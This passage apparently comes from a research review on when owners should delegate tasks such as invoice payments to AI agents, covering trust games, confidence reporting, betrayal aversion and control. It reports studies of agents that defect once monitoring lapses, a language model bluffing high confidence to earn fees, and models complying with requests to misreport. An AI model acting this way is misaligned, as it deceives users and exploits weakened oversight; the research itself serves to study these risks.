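An owner who has come to trust an agent will want to check it less, and an agent that has been waiting for this can then take advantage. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory to work out how much checking is worthwhile. Pairs of players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasts 50 rounds on average, and players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Checking whether the partner cooperated lowers the player's payoff by 0.25.

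Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and others play tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so requires a check every round. Han and colleagues add a trusting strategy, which checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then cooperates every round but checks only a quarter of the time, and returns to tit-for-tat if it finds a defection. They also add an exploiting strategy, which cooperates until the partner trusts it and then defects from then on.

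The trusting strategy is the most common one as long as each check lowers a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3. If checks don't lower the payoff at all, tit-for-tat does just as well, and if they lower it a lot, most players always defect. Once trust is established, an intermediate rate of checking does best, because checking too rarely lets exploiters spread and checking too often loses the payoff that players gain by skipping checks.

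High stakes favour exploiters unless the relationship is long. In a rough calculation with the default numbers, checking a quarter of the time instead of always raises the trusting player's payoff by about 0.19 per round. But an exploiter defects four times on average before the trusting player notices, compared with once against tit-for-tat. The three extra defections reduce the trusting player's payoff by 3 in total, which takes 16 rounds of less frequent checking to recover. If the stakes were ten times as high and each check still reduced the payoff by 0.25, recovery would take 160 rounds. Han and colleagues find that the trusting strategy almost disappears when interactions last only 20 rounds and the stakes are 1,000 times the default.

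Exploiters are assumed, as a worst case, to know exactly when their partner has started to trust them. An AI agent may know almost as much, since it could notice that approval requests have stopped. The trusting strategy's random checks at least prevent the agent from knowing which payments it could misdirect without being caught.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games and to players who sometimes defect by mistake. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure without knowing what either party thinks. Trust helps cooperation most when the temptation to defect is strong. It also helps when mistakes are moderately common, because two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after a single mistake, while a trusting player often doesn't notice the mistake and keeps cooperating.

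Overlooking an agent's mistake is less attractive when the agent has paid the wrong person, because the money is gone even if the relationship survives. Both papers' results also come from modelled players who copy successful strategies, not from observations of real users, and Han and colleagues offer theirs as hypotheses for experiments to test.

### The Confidence Game

An agent can also report how sure it is about a task. In the Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues, described earlier, the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it, reports high or low confidence, and earns a fee if the user delegates. The user revises their beliefs about the agent after each task, but sees whether it succeeds only if they delegate. If they do the task themselves, they learn nothing more about the agent.

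The user is uncertain about the agent's ability, meaning how often a task is easy for it, and about its honesty. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees.

Suppose a task is worth 10, doing it yourself takes an effort of 4, and delegating it carries a fee of 1. By the earlier formula, the user should delegate when the chance of success is above 1 − (4 − 1)/10 = 0.7. If the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, a user who could tell them apart would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones themselves.

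As explained earlier, strategic agents will not report honestly, because a user who believed every report would blame the agents' failures on bad luck. The reports can still be useful if enough agents are honest. If half of all tasks are easy and strategic agents always report high confidence, a high report is worth acting on as long as at least 73% of agents are honest. If 80% of tasks are easy, the user can delegate after a high report even when every agent bluffs, because the average success rate of 71% is already above the threshold for delegating, but the user then learns nothing from the report.

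Over two rounds, concern for its reputation only sometimes restrains a strategic agent. If the user trusts the agent enough to delegate again after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the relationship, the agent compares this round's fee with an 85% chance of losing the next round's. It bluffs every time if it gives this round more than about 46% of the total weight across the two rounds, and otherwise only some of the time. Greater trust therefore leads to more bluffing, because a trusting user is more likely to blame a failure on bad luck.

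The agent can also control what the user finds out. If it reports low confidence, the user does the task themselves and never sees the agent fail. In theory, a strategic agent might even report low confidence on an easy task, but only when the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

### The test with a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. They varied how honest and how able the user thought the agent was, and how much weight the first round had, which gave 100 situations. In each one, they asked the model for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one, again with success rates of 85% and 15%.

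The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. In situations where an agent should always bluff according to the theory, it bluffed 72% of the time. It may have bluffed less because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. Its stated estimate averaged 68%, when the user was certain to delegate. A model that predicted users better might bluff more.

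The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how often the model bluffed on hard tasks. Among the versions for which Arghal and colleagues report a rate, it ranged from 56% to 86%. The headline figure is the 56%, and it came from a prompt that explicitly told the model it was a strategic agent.

Averaged over these situations, as reported earlier, a trusting user lost 68% of the gains from delegation, and a wary user could not avoid 71% of that loss. The unavoidable share rose from 59% when the wary user thought honesty unlikely to 95% when they thought it very likely. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be better off with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents were highly able.

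These losses are less certain than the bluffing rates. The user was simulated by a formula that updates beliefs perfectly. The game had only two rounds. The researchers measured the model's behaviour in the first and assumed it would always bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The simulated user also never delegates a task just to learn about the agent, as a sensible owner might with a small bill.

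In the second experiment, with 478 mathematics questions, the model's overconfidence doubled inside the game. Only about a third of that increase came from higher stated confidence, which rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The rest came from a drop in accuracy from 0.73 to 0.67, which the researchers could not explain. The model's confidence also distinguished less well between right and wrong answers, which is a clearer sign that its reports were less useful. Its average confidence was 0.29 higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 0.14 higher inside it. In the game, the model reported complete certainty more than half the time.

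### New versions and shared models

All of these trust models assume that the second mover stays the same. An AI agent's developer can replace the underlying AI model between rounds while the agent's name and permissions stay the same.

The owner in the earlier example has seen ten correct payments and is 97% sure of having the better agent. Suppose the developer then releases a new version, and the owner thinks there is an even chance that it is as reliable as the old one. If it isn't, their belief returns to the original 0.6. Overall, their belief should fall to about 0.78, and the chance of a correct payment to just under 0.90. With a threshold of 0.90, the owner should go back to approving payments, though in this example one more correct payment would be enough to restore the agent's permission. An owner who does not notice the update will leave the permission in place.

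Updates can also leave people trusting an agent too little. An owner who gave up on an agent after two forged invoices has not seen how the updated version performs, and will not find out without trying it. The owner may continue to distrust the agent because of failures that the update fixed.

Frequent replacement also changes who has a reputation to protect. A version that the developer will withdraw next month has little future business, but the developer has plenty, and on Milgrom and Roberts's account this gives the developer a reason to invest in its reputation. Because that reputation covers many versions and products, it is weaker evidence of how the current version handles large payments than that version's own record of making them.

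The other difference is that one model can work for millions of users at once, which could make records far more informative. Arghal and colleagues note that their game applies equally to a crowd of anonymous users who share the same public information. If 1,000 firms each reported the results of ten payments, they would have a record of 10,000. An agent that gets 99% of payments right would almost certainly make a mistake in that many, whereas one firm would need years to tell it apart from an agent that gets 99.9% right. Pooling would also make a failure do more harm to the developer, since every customer would hear of it.

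A drawback of many firms using the same agent is that its failures are correlated. If ten firms employ ten bookkeepers, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling for a particular forged letterhead, the forger will almost never fool all ten. If the firms use the same agent and it has a 1% chance of having that weakness, there is a 1% chance that all ten lose money together. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because copies of a model receive different instructions and their output varies from run to run. Each owner's expected loss is the same in both cases, but a bank or insurer that covers all ten firms is much more likely to face all ten losses at once if they share an agent.

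Correlation also weakens the protection a shared record gives. In the ten-round trust game, the first mover stops trusting after one abuse, so it loses only one round. When a single model pays bills for a million firms, a forger who finds an invoice that fools it can send that invoice to all of them the same morning. The 10,000 correct payments would not have revealed the weakness if none of those invoices had used the trick.

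## Experiments on betrayal aversion toward people and machines

An owner's threshold for delegating depends partly on b, the extra loss people feel when someone they trusted lets them down. The earlier examples used an invented value of $3 for b. Economists have tried to measure it since the early 2000s, first between people and more recently between people and machines.

### Measuring the threshold

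Bohnet and Zeckhauser compared their two-choice trust game, described earlier, with two gambles that offered the first mover the same payoffs, $10 for playing safe and $15 or $8 for taking the risk. In the "risky dictator game", a random draw determined the outcome, and a passive second person received the $15 or $22 that a second mover would have. In the plain lottery, nobody else received anything.

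The researchers asked each first mover for a minimum acceptable probability (MAP) of getting the $15, because a simple yes or no would have depended partly on people's guesses about the odds. Meanwhile, every second mover decided how to split the money if trusted. Nine of the 31 (29%) chose the even split. If a first mover's MAP was no higher than the share of even splits in their session, their own partner's decision determined the payoffs. Otherwise, the first mover got the $10. For the two gambles, the researchers sealed the number 0.29 in an envelope, taped it to the blackboard, and later drew from 100 marbles, 29 of them white.

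In theory, people do best to answer truthfully under this procedure, because their answer can't change the true figure. Suppose the lowest figure at which someone would take the risk is 0.40. If they say 0.55 and the true figure is 0.50, they miss a gamble they wanted. If they say 0.25 and the true figure is 0.30, they must take a gamble they didn't want.

The mean MAP was 0.37 in the plain lottery, 0.32 in the risky dictator game and 0.54 in the trust game. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would have said 0.29 in all three. The difference between 0.37 and 0.32 was not statistically significant, so concern for the other person's payoff seems to have had little effect. The difference between 0.32 and 0.54 was significant, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal. If people value money dollar for dollar, a betrayal cost of about $3.35 would produce that difference,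 which happens to be close to the invented $3.

A dislike of giving up control would produce the same difference if it were worth only $1.54, because people would bear that loss whether or not their partner let them down. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their data can't rule this out, nor the possibility that people dislike having to judge a stranger or getting money through someone's kindness. They favour betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. The distinction matters for AI agents because software might not make its owner feel betrayed, but an owner who hands it the invoices still gives up control.

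### The six-country study

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment in five more countries and combined the results with the American ones, for a total of 833 students. The "matched lottery" in the table is the risky dictator game.

| Country | Mean MAP, trust game | Mean MAP, matched lottery | Difference | Second movers who honoured trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 35% |
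| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 32% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 29% |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | |

In every country, people wanted better odds from a person than from a random draw. The difference was statistically significant in Oman, the United States and Turkey, weakly significant in Switzerland, and not significant in Brazil or China. Each figure comes from only 20 to 50 people, so the ranking of countries is not very reliable. Women stated higher MAPs than men both for trusting a person and for the lottery, and the difference between the two MAPs was almost the same for both sexes.

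This caution can reduce earnings. In Turkey, 46% of second movers honoured trust, so trusting would have earned 11.2 points on average, compared with 10 for playing safe. But the average Turkish first mover was willing to trust only if at least 49% of second movers would honour it.

### Whether unknown odds explain the difference

A MAP is supposed to be unaffected by what someone expects other people to do. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that this is true only if people consider each possible probability separately, asking whether they would take the risk at 0.30, then at 0.31, and so on. Participants may instead see a single gamble with unknown odds, which economists call "ambiguity". Their guess about the odds and their feelings about not knowing them would then both affect the MAP. People may well guess differently about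 strangers' honesty than about a number in an envelope. Li and colleagues give numerical examples in which this reproduces the difference that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found, without any betrayal aversion.

They then ran an experiment in which 248 students in Rotterdam could win €15 by betting on one of three events. One group bet on the letter on a card from a deck whose mix of letters they didn't know. A second group bet on which of three snacks an anonymous partner would choose, and a third bet on which of three ways a partner in a trust game would choose to split the money. For each event, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered as good as the bet. They did the same for bets that paid if either of two events happened.

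If someone doesn't mind ambiguity, these "matching probabilities" must average one-third for single events and two-thirds for pairs, whichever event they think most likely, so the two averages add up to 1. A lower total means the person dislikes ambiguity. The total was 0.93 for the cards, 0.99 for the snacks and 1.05 for the trust game, and only the cards' total differed significantly from 1. Students were therefore no more reluctant to bet on a partner's trustworthiness than on a partner's taste in snacks, and they were more willing to bet on either than on the cards.

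The students did not distinguish enough between likely and unlikely events, and this insensitivity was greatest in the trust game. Their matching probabilities changed less between single events and pairs of events than they should have. If this insensitivity carries over to AI agents, owners will react too little to differences in reliability, whether or not they mind betrayal.

Li and colleagues report no betrayal aversion, but their bets may not have been a good way to detect it. A student who bets that their partner will be selfish wins €15 when the partner is selfish, which is quite different from handing over your own money and not getting it back. The experiment is better evidence that ambiguity can distort MAPs than that people aren't averse to betrayal.

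### Trusting a person more than a lottery

Another way to deal with ambiguity is to tell people the odds. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) gave 75 Cornell students $5 each to keep or pass to a partner. If a student passed it on, it grew to $20, and the partner either returned $10 or kept everything. The researchers had already collected the partners' decisions and sorted the partners into groups, so they could truthfully tell some students they had an 80% chance of a trustworthy partner and others a 46% chance. Each student also decided whether to bet the $5 on a lottery with the same odds and prize.

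At 80%, the students treated the two choices about equally, with 70% trusting the partner and 78% entering the lottery. At 46%, more students trusted the partner (54%) than entered the lottery (29%), which would have returned $4.60 on average for a $5 stake. Betrayal aversion predicts that fewer would trust the partner than enter the lottery.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both results can be right. People who can set conditions in advance, as in the MAP experiments, may set strict ones because they dislike being betrayed. When they must say yes or no to a particular person, refusing feels like insulting that person. In another of their experiments, more than 60% of participants trusted a partner already assigned to them, but only about 35% chose to trust when they would be assigned a partner only if they did.

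In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer test this explanation more directly. When the partner had to flip a coin instead of deciding, the share of participants who trusted fell from 67% to 44%, even though the coin gave them slightly better odds. Participants also said it was less rude to keep the money when a coin would decide. Across several studies, how uncomfortable people expected to feel about withholding trust predicted their choices better than their estimate of the odds did. They also expected to feel betrayed if their partner kept everything, but how betrayed they expected to feel did not predict whether they trusted.

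If this explanation is right, people have one less reason to trust AI agents. An owner may give a bookkeeper access to the bank account partly because refusing would be awkward, but few people would worry about insulting an invoice program. An AI agent could therefore miss out on trust given out of politeness, but also avoid the distrust caused by betrayal aversion. The net effect would depend on how the owner makes the decision. Betrayal aversion should matter more when the owner writes a general policy on who may make payments, and politeness should matter more when a particular employee asks for access.

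### Human and algorithmic advisers

*Till Tech Do Us Part*, by Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, tests whether people react to betrayal by an algorithm as they do to betrayal by a person. Kormylo's 2023 dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill*, contains an earlier version of the study and describes the experiment in detail. The 275 participants, recruited online, played 40 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they either decided how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser decide.

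Some participants had a human adviser, a business student called Brandon who appeared on the video call in professional dress. The others had an algorithm, shown only as a graphic. Both advisers used the same formula and so gave the same advice. Participants knew that people who used the adviser earned more on average.

After ten baseline rounds, one group read that the adviser earned more by investing more often and would occasionally over-invest on purpose. Another group read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors. Both warnings said that the problem increased the participant's risk and had caused a small share of past losses. A third group got no warning. Following the advice had the same expected return in all three groups, so the researchers could compare reactions to deliberate over-investing and to accidental errors. The table shows how often participants used the adviser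 in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Accidental errors | 45% | 49% |
| Deliberate over-investing | 29% | 46% |

The warning about accidental errors did not change how often people used Brandon. The warning about deliberate over-investing reduced use of Brandon by 16 percentage points but did not reduce use of the algorithm. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants warned about Brandon's incentives were more concerned about feeling betrayed, while those given the same warning about the algorithm were not.

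Avoiding Brandon also lowered participants' earnings. Those with a human adviser and no warning earned an average of $10.29, excluding a fixed participation fee. Those who also got the warning about deliberate over-investing earned $2.15 (about a fifth) less. This estimate is only weakly significant (p = 0.07), but in a second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, the loss was $2.13 (p = 0.003). Use of the human adviser fell by 12 points in that experiment, and use of the algorithm again did not fall. Without a warning, the students used the human adviser more often than the algorithm (42% of the time compared with 31%), so they didn't simply prefer machines.

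The error warning is a useful comparison, but it may not fully isolate the emotion. Someone who learns that an adviser has a conflict of interest could reasonably suspect the adviser of other harm that the warning left out. This suspicion makes more sense for Brandon, who could think of new ways to take advantage, than for an algorithm that follows fixed rules. Some of the 16-point drop could therefore reflect a lower estimate of p, the chance of a good outcome, rather than a higher b.

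Participants had also met Brandon, whereas the algorithm was only a picture on a waiting page. Kormylo suggests that meeting him may have increased trust and therefore concern about betrayal. If so, the results may partly reflect whether participants had met the adviser, and not only whether it was a person or a machine. Use of the algorithm also appeared to dip just after the warning before recovering, and the difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant over the first ten rounds after the warning.

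Older research suggests that people can feel betrayed by objects. Kormylo describes a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious accident. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second was safer, but only about a third of participants chose it.

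Kormylo's explanation is that air bags exist to protect people, while trading algorithms do not. If so, betrayal aversion depends more on the job than on whether a person or a machine does it. An owner might not be very bothered when an agent that sorts invoices makes a bad payment, but feel betrayed when an agent whose job is to catch forgeries misses one.

### Machines in the trust game

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, a 2025 paper by Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, comes closer to isolating betrayal. Participants played a trust game with either a person or a machine that made each choice as often as people did. The odds were therefore the same in both versions, and the researchers found no difference between them in participants' beliefs about their partner's behaviour or in their attitudes to ambiguity.

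Ambiguity attitudes affected trust, as Li and colleagues had argued they could. But the lower trust in people remained after the researchers controlled for those attitudes and for beliefs. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger in participants while they were deciding whether to trust a person. This is consistent with people anticipating how bad betrayal would feel.

*Effects of Algorithm Aversion and Betrayal Aversion on Trust in AI* (Takagi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the others. Its 284 participants stated minimum acceptable probabilities (MAPs) for a trust game with one of four partners: a person who decided deliberately, a person who decided at random, an AI that followed an algorithm, or an AI that decided at random. Participants knew how often the partner returned money. Trust did not depend on whether the partner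 was a person or an AI, or on whether it decided deliberately. Participants trusted all four partners more than an equivalent lottery.

These results contradict Bohnet and Zeckhauser more than they contradict the studies of machines. Takagi and colleagues found no betrayal aversion toward people, so there was none to remove by replacing the person with an AI. Politeness doesn't explain the results either, since it should not make anyone trust a random AI more than a lottery. Takagi and colleagues suggest that people are overconfident about cooperation and about algorithms. Describing a gamble as a game with a partner may also be enough on its own to make it more attractive, whatever the partner is.

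Measured betrayal aversion may also depend on whether researchers look at feelings or at choices. In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer sum up their comparison as "economically similar but emotionally different". A business owner might be angrier with a dishonest bookkeeper than with a faulty AI agent but still give both the same permissions.

Participants in most of these experiments make one decision or set a fixed threshold, but an owner deals with the same agent repeatedly. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had adults play a repeated trust game. Participants trusted AI and human partners about equally at the start, but as the game went on, they invested more with the AI and were more willing to keep investing after it failed to repay them. The researchers fitted a learning model to these choices and found that bad results changed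 participants' expectations of the AI less than those of a person.

A missing betrayal cost could explain some of this persistence, because another failure would hurt less. But the lower learning rate suggests a separate effect on p. In the earlier invoice example, one failure should outweigh about six successes. An owner who learns too little from an agent's failures would leave it in charge too long, even with the right threshold.

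### Agents that talk and explain

The machines in these experiments did little that could look intentional. Kormylo and colleagues' algorithm applied a formula, and the machine in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* reproduced what people had done. But a current AI agent may explain why it paid an invoice, apologise for a mistake and promise to be more careful. Vanneste and Puranam's theory, described earlier, predicts that people will feel more betrayed by an AI that seems more capable of thinking and planning. If they are right, results from algorithms that don't communicate will understate b for these agents.

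Early experiments with language models don't settle whether people are averse to betrayal by machines. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study in which people played five games and trusted the other player less when they knew its decisions came from ChatGPT. They expected it to be selfish and less fair than a person. That expectation is a low estimate of p, which could keep people from trusting the model even if they would not feel betrayed by it.

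The results are also compatible with the greater trust in machines reported in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*. Participants in that experiment had similar beliefs about the person and the machine, so beliefs could not explain the difference in trust. Irlenbusch surveyed experiments from 2020 to 2026 and likewise concludes that neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them fits the evidence.

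Researchers could test the prediction by combining these methods. They could record how often a language-model agent handles a task correctly, tell participants that rate, and ask for a MAP. Some participants would deal with the agent through a plain form, while others would first have a conversation with it. If conversation raised the MAP at the same stated success rate, that would suggest that talking makes a failure feel more like a betrayal. A matched lottery would show how much of the MAP is ordinary caution about risk. Researchers could also warn some participants of accidental errors and others of a conflict of interest, as Kormylo and colleagues did, to help show whether apparent intention matters.

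### The threshold without a betrayal cost

If people feel no betrayal cost toward AI agents, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's figures imply that the average threshold would fall from 0.54 to 0.32, so first movers would on average accept a failure rate of up to 68% instead of 46%.

The effect of betrayal aversion at higher stakes depends on whether the betrayal cost grows with the loss. If a bad payment leaves the owner with −$90, an owner with no betrayal cost can accept one bad payment in 21. A fixed cost of $3.35 hardly changes this, to one in 22. But in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, $3.35 was almost half the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. If the cost stays at that proportion, the owner should accept only one bad payment in 31 from a bookkeeper but could still accept one in 21 from the agent. The sums in the experiments were too small to show which assumption is closer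 to the truth.

None of this applies if the difference in MAPs comes from a dislike of giving up control. At the $1.54 calculated earlier, an owner would accept about one bad payment in 30, whether a bookkeeper or software made the payments.

A lower threshold for machines can be reasonable, because an owner who truly wouldn't mind being let down by software has less to lose by delegating. In Kormylo and colleagues' experiments, people who ignored the warning about the algorithm were right to do so, because its advice was still good. But a conflict of interest often does make advice worse, as in the Confidence Game, where the agent bluffs to earn its fee. Suppose a developer's incentives reduce an agent's accuracy from 97% to 94%, and a bad payment again leaves the owner with −$90. Delegating would then earn the owner an average of $8.70, down from $11.85 and below the $10 they would earn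 by doing the work themselves. An owner who feels no concern about betrayal by software may pay too little attention to a warning about such incentives and keep delegating when they should stop.

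## Experiments on keeping control and shifting blame

Whether an owner lets an agent pay invoices may not depend only on how good they think it is at the job. In the threshold formula, k is the value the owner places on control, and a positive k can lead them to keep the work even when the agent is reliable. But some decisions are a burden, especially when they could hurt someone else. The relief of not having to make them makes k negative, which can lead the owner to delegate despite doubts about the agent.

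### Paying to stay in charge

Economists first looked for k in experiments where people delegated to other people. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants played a game in which a boss either kept the right to choose a project or passed it to a subordinate. Bosses often kept the right when giving it up would have earned them more. Those in control also put in more effort than was worthwhile, and many subordinates put in too little.

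The bosses may have kept authority because they disliked risk or expected the subordinate to slack, not because they liked being in charge. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate these motives, using the point at which a boss was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. At that point, each option amounts to a gamble whose odds and prizes depend on the effort and project choice of whoever makes the decision.

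The experimenters then find each gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the boss considers just as good. The boss was indifferent between the two options, so the two sums would be equal if the boss cared only about money. If the gamble from keeping the decision is worth $10 and the gamble from delegating is worth $11, the boss must value the right to decide at $1, which is k. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap, since it affects both sums. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it could earn them.

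If k is $1 and the payoffs are those of the two-choice trust game, an owner would turn down an agent that gets 40% of payments right. Delegating would earn the owner $10.80 on average, but they would rather do the job themselves for $10 because the extra $0.80 is less than k.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that most people value choosing for its own sake, but a substantial minority would rather not choose. When people decide whether to delegate, they trade control against better results, and Schaap found that this trade-off depends on the context.

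The reasons for wanting control may also depend on whether the delegate is a human or an AI. People may like carrying out their own choices, resent interference from others, or enjoy having power over someone else's earnings. Power over others hardly matters when the delegate is software, so experiments between people could overstate k for an AI agent. Enjoyment of the work could have the opposite effect. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, respondents who worried that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less automation.

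### Reluctance to delegate to anyone

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ask how much of people's apparent distrust of algorithms is a reluctance to give up authority. They ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Distrust of AI in particular would make people less willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, while a dislike of giving up authority would make them less willing to delegate to either.

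Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they do better, may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making decisions oneself.

The comparison is good evidence against a special dislike of AI. It is weaker evidence that k is the cause, because participants who learn that the agent does better on average may still believe they are exceptions. They would then keep the decision out of overconfidence, even if they placed no value on control. The greater reluctance to delegate to a human could also reflect betrayal aversion.

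If k is the main obstacle, more proof of an agent's accuracy will do little to increase delegation, but letting people keep the final say might help. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants competed in a market and could let a self-learning algorithm set their prices. Between 45% and 86% delegated, and significantly more did when they could override the algorithm. Some of that increase may reflect prudence, since an override also lets people correct mistakes.

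People do not always use an override well. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, gave 292 participants a prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation increased uptake but made the final decisions less accurate.

Even an override that people use badly can be worth having if they would otherwise refuse to delegate. Suppose the owner with a k of $1 feels no loss of control as long as they can step in, but their meddling lowers the share of correct payments from 40% to 35%. They now delegate and earn $10.45 on average, which is less than the $10.80 they would earn by leaving the agent alone but more than the $10 from keeping the job.

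### Handing over a moral choice

Suppose the firm is short of cash and can pay only one of two small suppliers this month. The owner might gladly let the agent choose, even without thinking it is especially good at such decisions.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested this motive in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants could let a $5 donation go ahead, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. Or they could delegate the choice to another participant or, in a separate group, to an AI. Those who delegated would never learn which donation went ahead. The choice did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers carried out one decision in ten.

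In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to another person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. People who found the choice very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy, so indifference to the charities is unlikely to explain the results.

The second experiment also included a hypothetical version with no donation. Making the decision real raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% and lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. A wish to save effort would not produce these opposite changes, because delegating to the AI saved as much effort as delegating to a person.

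Hüholt and Szech think the AI gave people a more respectable excuse for delegating than another person did. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Only 19% of those who delegated to the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

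Participants also rated AI slightly higher when the stakes were real, but only if they could delegate to it. Those who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. This pattern is consistent with people raising their opinion of the AI because they wanted to use it. If real stakes had just made people think harder about AI, the second group's ratings should have changed too.

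An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) conflicts with the main result. It found that people were strongly reluctant to let an algorithm do a task that affected someone else's pay. Their task was mathematical and had right answers, unlike the donation choice. An AI may be a better excuse when nobody can show that it chose wrongly.

### Vague instructions

Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls and paid them a cent for every point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

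| Who reported | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Each report | 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

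More participants asked for a lie when they could do so less explicitly. The 15% figure should be read with caution because choosing any setting other than full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

Similarly, an owner who would never write "tell suppliers we've already paid" in instructions about invoices might be comfortable writing "hold on to our cash for as long as you can".

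In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate at all. About half did so whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vaguer. The vaguer methods did change what people asked the machine to do.

Most current agents take instructions in ordinary language, which can be explicit or vague. When participants wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In another task, participants had to declare income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they asked machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

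The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents obeyed. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current agents. The results on how people phrase their requests are less likely to be out of date.

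A bookkeeper who refuses to lie to a supplier protects both the supplier and the owner from the owner's worse impulses. An agent that does whatever it is told removes that protection. Most participants were not looking for a compliant accomplice, though an owner who was might prefer such an agent. After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74% said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

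### Milder judgement when a machine fails

Delegating to escape blame works only if others blame the delegator less. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether they do, with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The affected participant could add or deduct up to 40 units (€4) from the decision-maker's pay, and set the amount in advance for each possible case, depending on whether the decision-maker delegated and whether the outcome was a success or a failure.

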